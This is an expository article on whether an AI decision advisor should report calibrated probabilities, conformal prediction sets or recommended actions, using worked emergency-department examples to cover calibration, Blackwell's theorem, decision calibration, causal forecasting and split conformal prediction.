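# What an AI advisor should output: probabilities, prediction sets or recommended actions

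## Three ways to report the same forecast

An AI advisor is a system that makes a prediction to help a person, the user, decide what to do. Doctors, judges and lenders use such systems and usually make the final decision. The advisor can present its prediction by reporting how likely each outcome is, giving a short set of outcomes that probably contains the true one, or recommending an action.

The choice between these forms is a problem in statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed in the middle of the twentieth century. Machine learning has reopened the question. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that many classifiers output numbers that look like probabilities but do not behave like them. Conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into sets that contain the true answer at a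 guaranteed rate, has made sets easy to produce, but this does not establish that they help people decide.

### One patient, three messages

In an invented example, with numbers chosen for the arithmetic rather than medical realism, a patient comes to an emergency department with a fever and chest pain. A model gives a 70% chance of a viral infection, 26% of a bacterial infection and 4% of a blood clot in the lung. The doctor can send the patient home, prescribe antibiotics or admit the patient to hospital. Each combination of action and true illness has a loss, a number for how bad that action is if the patient has that illness.

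| Action | Viral (70%) | Bacterial (26%) | Lung clot (4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 30 | 1000 | 47.8 |
| Antibiotics | 10 | 5 | 800 | 40.3 |
| Admit | 30 | 25 | 20 | 28.3 |

The last column weights each loss by its probability and adds the results:

- Send home: 0.70 × 0 + 0.26 × 30 + 0.04 × 1000 = 47.8
- Antibiotics: 0.70 × 10 + 0.26 × 5 + 0.04 × 800 = 40.3
- Admit: 0.70 × 30 + 0.26 × 25 + 0.04 × 20 = 28.3

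Admission is the best response, meaning the action with the lowest expected loss for someone who takes the forecast as correct. This is entirely because of the possible clot. If the illness is an infection of either kind, the loss from antibiotics is 20 points lower than the loss from admission. But the clot, which has a 4% chance, accounts for 40 of the 47.8 points of expected loss from sending the patient home.

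The advisor can send the three probabilities, the 95% prediction set {viral, bacterial}, or the single word "admit". The set excludes the clot because the two infections together have a 96% probability, which is above 95%.

A doctor can use the probabilities to redo the sums above, while the recommendation "admit" requires no calculation. The set is harder to act on because it doesn't rank its members. Hullman and colleagues list several ways a person might turn a set into a decision, and for this patient, small variations on them lead to every action in the table. A doctor who treats the two infections as equally likely expects a loss of 15 from sending the patient home, 7.5 from antibiotics and 27.5 from admission, and so prescribes antibiotics. A doctor who follows the worst-case rule, which picks the action with the smallest maximum loss over the outcomes in the set, also prescribes antibiotics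 (10, against 30 for either alternative). Another doctor takes the clot as ruled out and knows from experience that viral infections outnumber bacterial ones by about 70 to 26. She sends the patient home, for an expected loss of 8.1 against 8.6 for antibiotics. A more careful doctor remembers that a 95% set can miss the true outcome 5% of the time, assigns that 5% to the clot, and admits the patient.

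### Calibration, coverage and private information

One patient cannot show whether "4%" was a good forecast. That takes many patients, so suppose that the same department sees three sorts, in these proportions:

| Patients per 100 | Viral | Bacterial | Clot | Prediction set | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 26% | 4% | viral, bacterial | admit |
| 40 | 70% | 30% | 0% | viral, bacterial | antibiotics |
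| 20 | 50% | 20% | 30% | all three | admit |

A forecast is calibrated if, across the cases where the advisor gives it, each outcome's frequency matches its stated probability. Over a long run of patients with the 70/26/4 forecast, for example, 4% turn out to have a clot, and likewise for every other number in the table. Calibration matters for decisions because no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a lower expected loss than the best response, as Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recall in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*.

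The matching measure for sets is coverage, which is how often the set contains the truth. If the forecasts in the table are calibrated, the sets contain the true illness for 98.4% of patients, comfortably above the target. This average over all cases is marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the rate for cases of one kind, and it can be much lower. Here, all the misses are patients with a clot, the illness with the largest losses. Of the 7.6 patients per 100 who have a clot, 6 get a set that includes it, which is 79%.

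Private information is anything the user knows about the case that the advisor does not. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who notices something in a patient's manner that no record contains. A calibrated forecast can be right on average over all the model's data and still be wrong for patients with that manner.

### Blackwell's comparison

The statistician David Blackwell gave the general method for determining whether one format is better than another for every user, whatever the decision. He used "experiment" to mean any source of messages whose odds depend on the truth, which includes both a blood test and an AI advisor. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, for any set of actions, a user can attain with it every pattern of expected losses attainable with the other. He proved that this holds whenever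 someone could produce the second experiment's messages from the first's by relabelling, merging or adding noise, without further information about the truth. A message produced this way is now called a garbling.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument that the original message can never be worse for the user than a garbled version of it. Suppose a user has a good rule for acting on the garbled message. Given the original instead, the user can garble it privately and apply the same rule, with the same expected loss. The original may also allow a better rule.

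The converse took longer to prove, and in 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removed that restriction. So if one message is not a garbling of another, the first does strictly better in some decision problem, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how to construct one.

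The advisor can compute both the prediction set and the recommendation from the probabilities, so both are garblings of the probabilities. A perfect user knows how often each message occurs with each outcome, updates by Bayes' rule and then minimises expected loss. Such a user can never gain by receiving either one instead of the probabilities, and how much they lose depends on the decision.

Hullman and colleagues measure that with a quantity that Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, had worked out for charts. Write R∅ for the expected loss of a perfect user who gets no message and must choose one fixed action for every case, and R for the expected loss of the same user with the message. The value of the signal is

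Δ = R∅ − R.

Wu and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is 5 °C every night, but the spread around it varies. A chart showing only the expected low cannot improve the decision, because it is the same every night. A chart that also shows the spread lets a user who decides optimally salt only on the riskier nights, which cuts the expected loss from about 8.0 to 5.7 points in their example.

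In the emergency department, a doctor who receives no message does best to admit everyone, for an average loss of 27.9. With the probabilities, she admits patients with a 4% or 30% chance of a clot and prescribes antibiotics to those with no chance of one, for an average loss of 19.9. The recommendation leads to the same actions and average loss. With the prediction set, she can't distinguish patients with a 4% chance from those with no chance, so she does best to prescribe antibiotics to both groups, and the average loss is 24.7. The patient from the opening case then gets antibiotics and has an expected loss of 40.3, which is 12 points more than necessary.

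Suppose a different user, a radiology manager, receives the same messages and has to decide whether to hold a scanner slot for each patient. She loses 10 points whenever she holds a slot, and 100 points if she doesn't hold one and the patient has a clot. She should hold a slot whenever the chance of a clot is above 10%.

| Message | Doctor's average loss | Value to the doctor | Manager's average loss | Value to the manager |
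|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Prediction set | 24.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Recommended action | 19.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Probabilities | 19.9 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The set is as useful to the manager as the probabilities, because only the 30% patients get a set that includes the clot. The recommendation is less useful to her, because "admit" covers both the 4% and the 30% patients, so she holds slots for all sixty. Neither the set nor the recommendation can be worked out from the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them, and which one is better depends on the user's losses.

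The probabilities and the recommendation are equally useful to the doctor, who has the same losses as the advisor and knows nothing beyond what the model has seen. Hullman and colleagues observe that for any such user, the full distribution over outcomes is equivalent to being told the best action, a result closely related to what economists call the revelation principle. If all users were like this, an advisor could report either the probabilities or the action, and use sets only when the model can offer nothing better. The dispute over formats is about users with different values or knowledge, models with inaccurate probabilities, and people who do not reason like Bayesians.

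### Four ways to fall short of the ideal

The recommendation to admit depends on someone's value judgement that a needless night in hospital is a loss of 30 points. A patient who dreads hospitals, or who has small children alone at home, may put the loss higher. Adding more than 12 points to each admission loss makes antibiotics the better choice. Redoing the calculation requires the probabilities, so someone given only the recommendation cannot do it, and may never learn that the answer depended on a number they would have disputed.

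A recommendation is also less useful when the doctor has information the model lacks. Suppose she has just seen a scan that rules out a clot but reveals nothing about the type of infection. If she has the probabilities, she can remove the 4% for a clot, rescale the rest to 73% and 27%, and send the patient home at an expected loss of 8.1. If she has only the recommendation and follows it, the expected loss is 28.6. She might guess that the recommendation was based on the risk of a clot, but the message does not include the reason.

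The value of advice to such a doctor is what it adds to her own knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines this marginal value as the value of both sources together minus the value of the human's source alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure that takes the person's existing decisions as the baseline. The marginal value of advice can differ greatly from its value in isolation. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which the doctor's evidence and the AI's justify treatment only when combined, so each is worth almost nothing alone. Conversely, an excellent model adds nothing if its output only duplicates what the doctor already knows.

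The model can also be wrong. Admission beats antibiotics only when the chance of a clot is above 2.5%. A model that reports 4% when the right figure is 2% will wrongly recommend admission, though an error of two percentage points would look trivial in most accuracy statistics. Reporting the probabilities would mislead a trusting user just as badly, but a sceptical user could at least see that the case for admission depends on a small probability.

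All of this favours reporting probabilities, but users may misread them. A doctor in a hurry may treat 4% as nothing and send the patient home, at an expected loss of 47.8. Given "admit", she would have admitted the patient, at an expected loss of 28.3. The recommendation is a garbled version of the probabilities, yet it leads to a better decision here. Blackwell's theorem rules this out only for a user who acts optimally on the probabilities.

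Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how narrow the exemption is. Among updating rules that apply a fixed distortion to the correct beliefs, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps in some decision. Overreaction is the more dangerous error. In his example (restated in losses), a user starts at 50% and can take an action that adds 30 points of loss if a hypothesis is false and removes 20 if it is true, so acting is worthwhile only above 60%. A message that should move her to 56% moves her to 62.5% instead, so she acts and loses 1.9 points on average. Without the message, she would not have acted and would have lost nothing.

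Underreaction is milder, but it also breaks the theorem. A user who shifts her beliefs only half as far as she should can never do worse with information than with none, but she can do worse with more information than with less. Whitmeyer compares a source with two possible messages to a strictly more informative one with three. In his example, the coarser source saves her 5 points on average and the finer one about 4.6, because the finer source sometimes sends a middling message that she should act on but doesn't.

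A more familiar mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model's 4% already accounts for a reassuring blood test, but the doctor sees the same test and lowers the figure to 2%. That puts it below the 2.5% line, so she prescribes antibiotics. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect, and they find that its effect depends on how much the user's evidence overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even a user who makes the mistake gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and a strong one improves them. With heavy overlap, it is always better either for her to decide without the advice or for the AI to decide without her. These findings come from a model of behaviour, and how closely doctors resemble it is an empirical question.

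Attention is also limited. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who wants only good decisions and a receiver who also wants to limit the effort of taking in information. With two possible outcomes, the sender should always disclose all the information. With three or more, as for the patient with the fever, withholding some information can focus the receiver's attention on what matters and lead to better decisions.

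So the formats differ in who has to know what, and in whose mistakes do the harm.

| Format | What the user must supply | What the advisor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | A loss for every action and outcome; the arithmetic; a sound way of adding private information without counting shared evidence twice | Calibrated probabilities for every outcome, including rare ones; no knowledge of the user's losses |
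| Prediction set | Losses for the outcomes in the set; a rule for choosing among them; a view of what an outcome outside the set would cost | Scores from a model and held-out cases on which to check coverage; a target such as 95%; no calibrated probabilities |
| Recommended action | Grounds for believing that the advisor's losses match the user's own, and that no private information would change the answer | The list of possible actions; the user's losses; probabilities accurate enough to put the right action first |

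## The case for reporting probabilities

A forecast separates how likely each outcome is from how much each mistake matters. The advisor estimates the likelihoods and users apply their own losses, so one forecast can serve people who want different things. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, explain why a seller of predictions needs this separation. A company that sells one skin-disease model to many clinics cannot train it for each clinic's losses, because the clinics offer different treatments and weigh errors differently, and even a single clinic's losses change as the available treatments change.

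Suppose the emergency department buys a fast scanner that detects every clot, and each scan adds 10 points of loss. For the patient with the 70/26/4 forecast, the doctor can now scan first, admit the patient if there is a clot and otherwise send the patient home. Her expected loss is 10 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.26 × 30 = 18.6, compared with 28.3 for admitting the patient without a scan. The forecast needs no change, but an advisor that sends only "admit" will keep sending it until someone adds the scan to its list of actions.

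Probabilities also let users combine the forecast with information the advisor lacks. Both advantages depend on the forecast being calibrated and on users being able to do the arithmetic. Experiments are needed to test whether they can.

### Why nothing beats the best response

The optimality of best responding to a calibrated forecast takes only a few lines to prove. Write v for a forecast, v_y for the probability it gives to outcome y, and ℓ(a, y) for the loss from action a when the outcome is y. Take any rule for turning forecasts into actions, and suppose it picks action a when the forecast is v. Calibration means that outcome y occurs in a fraction v_y of the cases with forecast v, so the rule's average loss over those cases is

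Σ_y v_y ℓ(a, y).

This is the same sum that the user minimises to find the best response. The rule therefore cannot do better than the best response in the cases with forecast v. The same is true for every other forecast, so the rule cannot do better overall. The proof assumes nothing about ℓ, so it holds for every user.

It also follows that the average loss users calculate in advance is the average loss their decisions will produce. Zhao and colleagues call this accurate loss estimation and consider it important because users learn many outcomes late or never, as when a hospital loses touch with its patients.

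The theorem compares only rules that use the forecast alone. It also doesn't guarantee that the forecast is informative. An advisor that gives every patient in the department the same forecast, 66% viral, 26.4% bacterial and 7.6% clot, is perfectly calibrated, since those are the overall rates. The doctor's best response is to admit everyone, for an average loss of 27.9, the same as with no message. A calibrated advisor can therefore be vague, and one with interests of its own can exploit this.

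### Adding what the doctor knows

Suppose the doctor notices a sign that appears in half of the patients without a clot but in only 5% of those with one. It is ten times less likely with a clot than without. Among 1,000 patients with the 70/26/4 forecast, the numbers come out like this:

| | Viral | Bacterial | Clot | Chance of a clot | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 350 | 130 | 2 | 0.4% | Antibiotics | 11.9 |
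| Sign absent | 350 | 130 | 38 | 7.3% | Admit | 28.0 |

For a patient with the sign, the expected loss is 11.9 for antibiotics, 12.2 for sending the patient home and 28.6 for admission. Over the 1,000 patients, a doctor who uses both the forecast and the sign has an average loss of 20.3, compared with 28.3 if she ignores the sign and admits everyone.

She can do this without the table by using Bayes' rule. She multiplies each probability by the relative likelihood of the sign with that illness, which leaves the two infections at 0.70 and 0.26 and reduces the clot from 0.04 to 0.004. Dividing by the total, 0.964, gives 72.6%, 27.0% and 0.4%. Her figure of ten can be quite rough, because antibiotics are the best choice whenever the sign is between about 1.6 and 16 times less likely with a clot than with an infection. Beyond 16, she should send the patient home.

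The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same illness, the model's inputs carry no information about who has the sign. This assumption can fail if, for example, the sign is easy breathing and the model has already used the patient's oxygen level. Among patients with the same oxygen level, easy breathing might be only 1.5 times less likely with a clot. The right probability of a clot would then be 2.7%, and admission would still be best, at 28.4 against 30.0 for antibiotics. A doctor who applies the full factor of ten makes the wrong choice because she has counted part of the evidence twice. To avoid this, she has to know the model's inputs, which she cannot learn from the probabilities alone.

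The table also shows how far off a calibrated forecast can be for a doctor with private information. The 4% is right for the 1,000 patients together, but ten times too high for those with the sign and little more than half the true rate for those without it. A doctor who defers to the forecast because she can't put a number on the sign loses the whole gain of 8 points. Hullman and colleagues point out that the damage from deferring is greatest when the user's private information is enough to determine the answer and the model's inputs are worthless.

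Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires a forecast to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. Ideally the groups would reflect everything the doctor sees. Since nobody can record all of that, Hullman and colleagues suggest grouping cases by the doctor's prediction and the model's. For each pair of predictions, the combined forecast should match the observed outcome rates. This requires a record of doctors' unaided predictions and much more data than ordinary calibration. Hullman and colleagues consider collecting that much data impractical even for a moderately large number of outcomes. A recommendation alone is no safer for this doctor, because it rests on the same 4% and gives her less information to correct.

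### How much data full calibration needs

If there are only three possible illnesses, a hospital can check calibration by grouping patients by the forecast they received and counting the diagnoses in each group. This becomes infeasible when there are many possible outcomes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of cases needed just to tell a perfectly calibrated advisor from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

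They compare two advisors that give forecasts from the same long list, each equally often. With the honest advisor, every outcome is a fresh draw from the stated probabilities. With the faulty one, the first outcome after each forecast is also drawn from those probabilities, but every later case with that forecast has the same outcome. The faulty advisor's probabilities are badly wrong, because each forecast is always followed by the same outcome. But no test can distinguish the two advisors until some forecast has come up twice. As in the birthday problem, the number of cases this takes is roughly the square root of the number of possible forecasts.

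The number of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of outcomes, which is often in the thousands for image classifiers. An advisor that always rules out half of the outcomes and treats the rest as equally likely has 252 possible forecasts with ten outcomes, 184,756 with twenty and about 155 million with thirty. If all of these forecasts are equally common, the first repeat comes after an average of about 15,600 cases with thirty outcomes and about 430 million with sixty.

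Developers therefore settle for weaker conditions, such as class-wise calibration, which requires the probability of each outcome to be right on its own. Gopalan and colleagues show how weak this condition can be, using a classifier that gives a photograph a 20% chance of showing a cat and a 20% chance of showing a dog. Both numbers can be right on their own while the chance of "cat or dog" is far from 40%. The 20% for cats is an average over photographs with different forecasts for dogs, so errors can cancel in that average but remain in the sum. Most decisions, like the doctor's, depend on several outcomes together, so the probabilities must be right jointly.

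### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a condition that keeps only the part of calibration that matters for decisions. A forecast is decision calibrated for a user if it is right on average over all the cases in which it leads to the same best response. Write f for the forecast and Y for the outcome, recorded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. For each action a, the condition is

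E[(Y − f) · 1{the best response to f is a}] = 0.

In the emergency department, the best response is admission for 60 patients in every 100 and antibiotics for the other 40. The condition therefore requires two checks. Among the 60, the forecasts average 63.3% viral, 24% bacterial and 12.7% clot, and the actual frequencies must match those averages. Among the 40, the actual frequencies must likewise match that group's average forecasts. Nobody has to check the patients with a 4% chance of a clot separately from those with a 30% chance.

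When a forecast fails, Zhao and colleagues repair it in rounds. Their algorithm finds the grouping of cases with the largest average errors and shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error. If only 9% of the 60 patients had clots, for example, every clot forecast in the group would fall by 3.7 percentage points. Patients at 4% would drop to 0.3% and get antibiotics instead. This changes the groups, so the algorithm checks again. It stops within a fixed number of rounds, and the repairs do not increase the squared error of the forecasts.

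Zhao and colleagues tested decision calibration on photographs of skin lesions with seven possible conditions, using a network that was about 90% accurate. Before recalibration, the true loss for a hospital deciding whether to treat was generally much higher than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the two almost matched, but decisions improved only slightly on average over 500 randomly generated loss tables. On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 classes, the benefits were smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. These results are better evidence that decision calibration makes the expected loss trustworthy than that it leads to better choices. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee is for the hospital across all its patients, not for any one patient.

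One objection to decision calibration is that the advisor has to know its users' decisions in advance, which loses some of the appeal of a forecast made for everyone. A forecast that is decision calibrated for the doctor can harm the radiology manager, who holds a scanner slot whenever the chance of a clot is above 10%. Suppose the true clot rate is 19% among the patients with a 4% forecast and zero among those with a 30% forecast. There are still 7.6 clots among the 60 patients, so the forecast can pass the doctor's checks, and her average loss is unchanged because she admits all 60 anyway. But the manager holds slots for the 20 patients who have no clots, so her average loss is 9.6, compared with 7.6 if she had no forecast.

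Zhao and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to aim for decision calibration for every possible loss table with at most K actions. This requires only the number of actions the advisor's users have. The data required grow polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of actions and outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues reply that computation is still an obstacle, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do the recalibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues get around this in practice with a search method that isn't guaranteed to find the worst error.

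| What the advisor knows about its users | What it has to achieve | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full calibration | Data grow exponentially with the number of outcomes |
| How many actions they have | Decision calibration for every loss table of that size | Enough data is realistic, but the computation is hard in the worst case |
| Their actions and losses | Decision calibration for those users | One set of averages per user and action, repeated for each new user |

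The sharp cut-offs between actions make the computation hard, so Gopalan and colleagues compromise by replacing them with gradual ones. The resulting condition ensures that the summed probability of any group of outcomes, such as all the animal classes in an image classifier, is close to a calibrated forecast. The running time is polynomial in the number of outcomes for any fixed tolerance, though it rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

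### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Decision calibration is weaker than full calibration, so the proof that best response is optimal no longer applies. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) found that a cautious user should still best respond.

For each forecast v, let q(v) be the true outcome probabilities among the cases that receive it. Full calibration would mean that q(v) = v for every v. If the user knows only that the forecast has passed certain checks, any q consistent with those checks might be true. Call the set of all such q Q. The robust rule chooses an action for each forecast so that the largest average loss over Q is as small as possible. It guards against the worst case among possible error rates, whereas a worst-case rule based on a prediction set guards against the worst case among possible diagnoses.

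Here are three of the admissible realities for the doctor. In each, the 60 patients have the same overall mix of illnesses.

| True clot rate where the forecast is 4% | True clot rate where it is 30% | Average loss if she admits all 60 | Average loss if she gives antibiotics to the 4% patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% | 27.5 | 35.5 |
| 0% | 38% | 27.5 | 14.2 |
| 19% | 0% | 27.5 | 115.5 |

Admitting all 60 is her best response to the forecasts, and its average loss is the same in every row. The general proof uses the same property. Within a group of cases that all get the same action, the average loss depends only on the average outcome frequencies, which decision calibration has fixed. So the best response has the same average loss in every admissible reality. In one of those realities the forecast is exactly right, and no rule beats the best response there. Any other rule therefore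 loses at least as much in that reality as the best response does in every reality, so its worst case is at least as bad.

Weaker checks lead to more cautious rules. If the doctor knows nothing about the forecast's reliability, the robust rule is to ignore it and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, which means admitting everyone. If she knows only that the forecasts are right on average over the whole department, the robust rule is to best respond to the overall rates, which again means admitting everyone, for an average loss of 27.9. Kiyani and colleagues show that once the checks include one for each of her actions, the robust rule is to best respond to the forecast, for an average loss of 19.9, and further checks don't change it. The result also holds for several users at once if the forecast passes the checks for each of them.

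The guarantee covers only the worst case. In the second row of the table, a doctor who gave antibiotics to the 4% patients would have done much better than one who trusted the forecast. A doctor can't know that she is in that row, but if she has good reason to think so, she should not feel bound by the theorem. The third row is just as admissible, though it seems far-fetched because the model ranks patients backwards. The guarantee also weakens if the forecast passes its checks only approximately. The possible shortfall grows in proportion to the error in the averages, the number of actions and how sharply losses respond to the probabilities. Losses respond very sharply here, since raising the probability of a clot by one percentage point adds about 10 points to the loss from sending a patient home.

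Kiyani and colleagues note that ordinary training can provide a usable check even when nobody has calibrated an advisor for the user's decision. If a model's last layer is linear and training has minimised its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. They derived the robust rule for this case and tested it on data about bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. On ordinary test data, the rule did worse by about 0.01 in both cases than the best response, which earned 0.47 for bicycles and 0.22 for houses. When they altered the outcomes to hurt the best response as much as possible while still passing the check, the robust rule did better by 0.019 for bicycles and 0.011 for houses. Since they built the alterations from the theory, this confirms that the method works as designed but not that real errors take that form.

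The argument from private information also depends on which losses the forecast is decision calibrated for. If it is decision calibrated only for the doctor's standard choice, she has no assurance about patients with the sign, because the 4% that she multiplies by a tenth may not be the true rate for anyone. But multiplying the probability of a clot by a tenth ranks her actions the same way as multiplying the clot column of her loss table by a tenth, so a doctor who has seen the sign is equivalent to a user with different losses. An advisor that is decision calibrated for every loss table with three actions therefore covers her too, provided that the sign is independent of the model's inputs given the diagnosis.

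### Forecasts of what an action would cause

The optimality proof relies on outcome frequencies being the same whatever rule the user follows. That holds for the emergency department patient, because the doctor's choice cannot change whether the patient had a clot on arrival. But many medical models forecast death, survival or a heart attack, and those outcomes depend on the treatment.

A model trained on past patients predicts what will happen to new patients if they receive the same kind of care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk under current care and give the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave low risks to patients with asthma because they had often received effective intensive care in hospital. Sending them home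 would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for people in their data who started taking statins during those ten years. A person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later received the drug.

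Adding the treatment to the model's inputs does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues apply a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk to a woman who smokes and takes medication for her blood pressure. The model puts her five-year risk at 11%, but this falls to 8% if the input is changed to "no medication". People who take the drug have usually had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model, so the lower figure is no reason for her to stop. Training only on untreated patients leads to the same error, because they differ from treated patients in the same ways. Yet a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, found that all of them used only patients who had received it, although 11 mainly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

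Using such forecasts can also make them come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the situation might be as follows:

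| Tumour | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Forecast under current care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated on past patients. If the centre treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, it gives radiotherapy to those who gain nothing from it and withholds it from those who would benefit. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%. Yet the model now looks better by AUC, a common measure equal to the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two types of tumour are equally common, AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

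*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with ECMO. A hospital might reasonably decide not to offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model puts recipients of stem-cell transplants with severe lung failure in that group, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive it. The technology may have improved enough to help them, but the hospital would not find out.

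In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed a change, since the model forecast 40% survival and only 20% survived. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a forecast of this kind is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed patients' outcomes. A given kind of patient gets the same forecast both times, so if the forecast matched the survival rate both times, that rate did not change. Either their treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. The theorem is for a simple setting, with one treatment that either everyone or no one received before doctors used the model, but it undermines the idea that lasting calibration is a sign of a useful model.

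For outcomes like these, the advisor has to report a separate forecast for each action, such as 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. The user then weights each action's losses by the probabilities forecast for that action. Such forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 40% of all the patients given a 40% forecast with radiotherapy would survive if they all received it. Past records do not directly show whether this is true.

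Randomised trials are the best source of data for these forecasts because chance decides who gets the treatment, so ordinary prediction methods are enough. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. The alternative is to apply causal inference methods to records of routine care. According to van Geloven and colleagues, those records must include when treatment started and stopped and every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, including factors that change over time. If doctors acted on something unrecorded, the forecasts can be wrong in a way that more data will not fix. To find out whether the resulting model helps patients, both groups recommend a trial that gives it to some hospitals or doctors and not to others.

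An advisor that recommends actions needs the same causal knowledge, so changing the format does not avoid the problem. But needing this knowledge does narrow the claim that one forecast can serve everyone. Users can still weigh the losses themselves, so two patients who feel differently about side effects can use the same pair of survival rates. However, the advisor must now take into account which actions they are considering. A forecast of who will survive needs new evidence for every new treatment, whereas a new scanner required no change to a forecast of who has a clot.

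## The case for reporting sets of plausible outcomes

Calibrating probabilities fully takes an unrealistic amount of data when there are many possible outcomes, and the weaker conditions used instead depend on who the users are. A prediction set guarantees only its coverage, the probability that it contains the true outcome. An advisor can achieve this with a badly calibrated model and a modest number of past cases. For users who care more about limiting their losses than about keeping their average loss low, a well-designed set is as good as the full probabilities.

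### How split conformal prediction works

Developers usually build these sets with split conformal prediction. They set aside cases that the model has not trained on and whose outcomes they know. They give each case a score that is high when the model gave the true outcome a low probability. The simplest score is 1 minus that probability.

Suppose the emergency department sets aside 99 patients, with these results:

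| Score | True illness and its forecast | Patients | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Viral, forecast at 70% | 55 | 55 |
| 0.50 | Viral, forecast at 50% | 10 | 65 |
| 0.70 | Bacterial or clot, forecast at 30% | 18 | 83 |
| 0.74 | Bacterial, forecast at 26% | 10 | 93 |
| 0.80 | Bacterial, forecast at 20% | 4 | 97 |
| 0.96 | Clot, forecast at 4% | 2 | 99 |

The next step is to choose a threshold. With n held-out cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, and the 95th lowest score is 0.80. A new patient's set contains every illness whose score is 0.80 or less, meaning a forecast of at least 20%. The patient with the 70/26/4 forecast gets {viral, bacterial}, and a patient with a 50/20/30 forecast gets all three illnesses.

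To see why this works, imagine the doctor already knows the new patient's illness and adds that patient's score to the other 99. The method assumes that the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, and has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. When it is, it can't be higher than the 95th lowest of the other 99 scores, so the true illness is in the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the formal proof.

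The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any model, though a poor model needs larger sets to achieve the same coverage. The guarantee for a 95% set requires only 19 held-out cases, however many outcomes are possible. With fewer cases, the formula points past the end of the list of scores, so the set has to include every outcome. With 99 held-out patients, coverage would be exactly 95% if there were no ties, but the ties in this department raise it to 98.4%.

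The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out patients as well as over new patients. With 99 held-out patients and no ties, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Hullman and colleagues note that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out patients, so reducing it to 0.2 points takes a hundred times as many patients.

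Exchangeability is the more fragile assumption. It fails if the department calibrates the sets in summer and uses them in flu season. The computer scientist Ben Recht also points out that decisions based on the sets can change the distribution of cases, an objection discussed in the blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (Hullman, 2024).

### Average coverage and coverage for each patient

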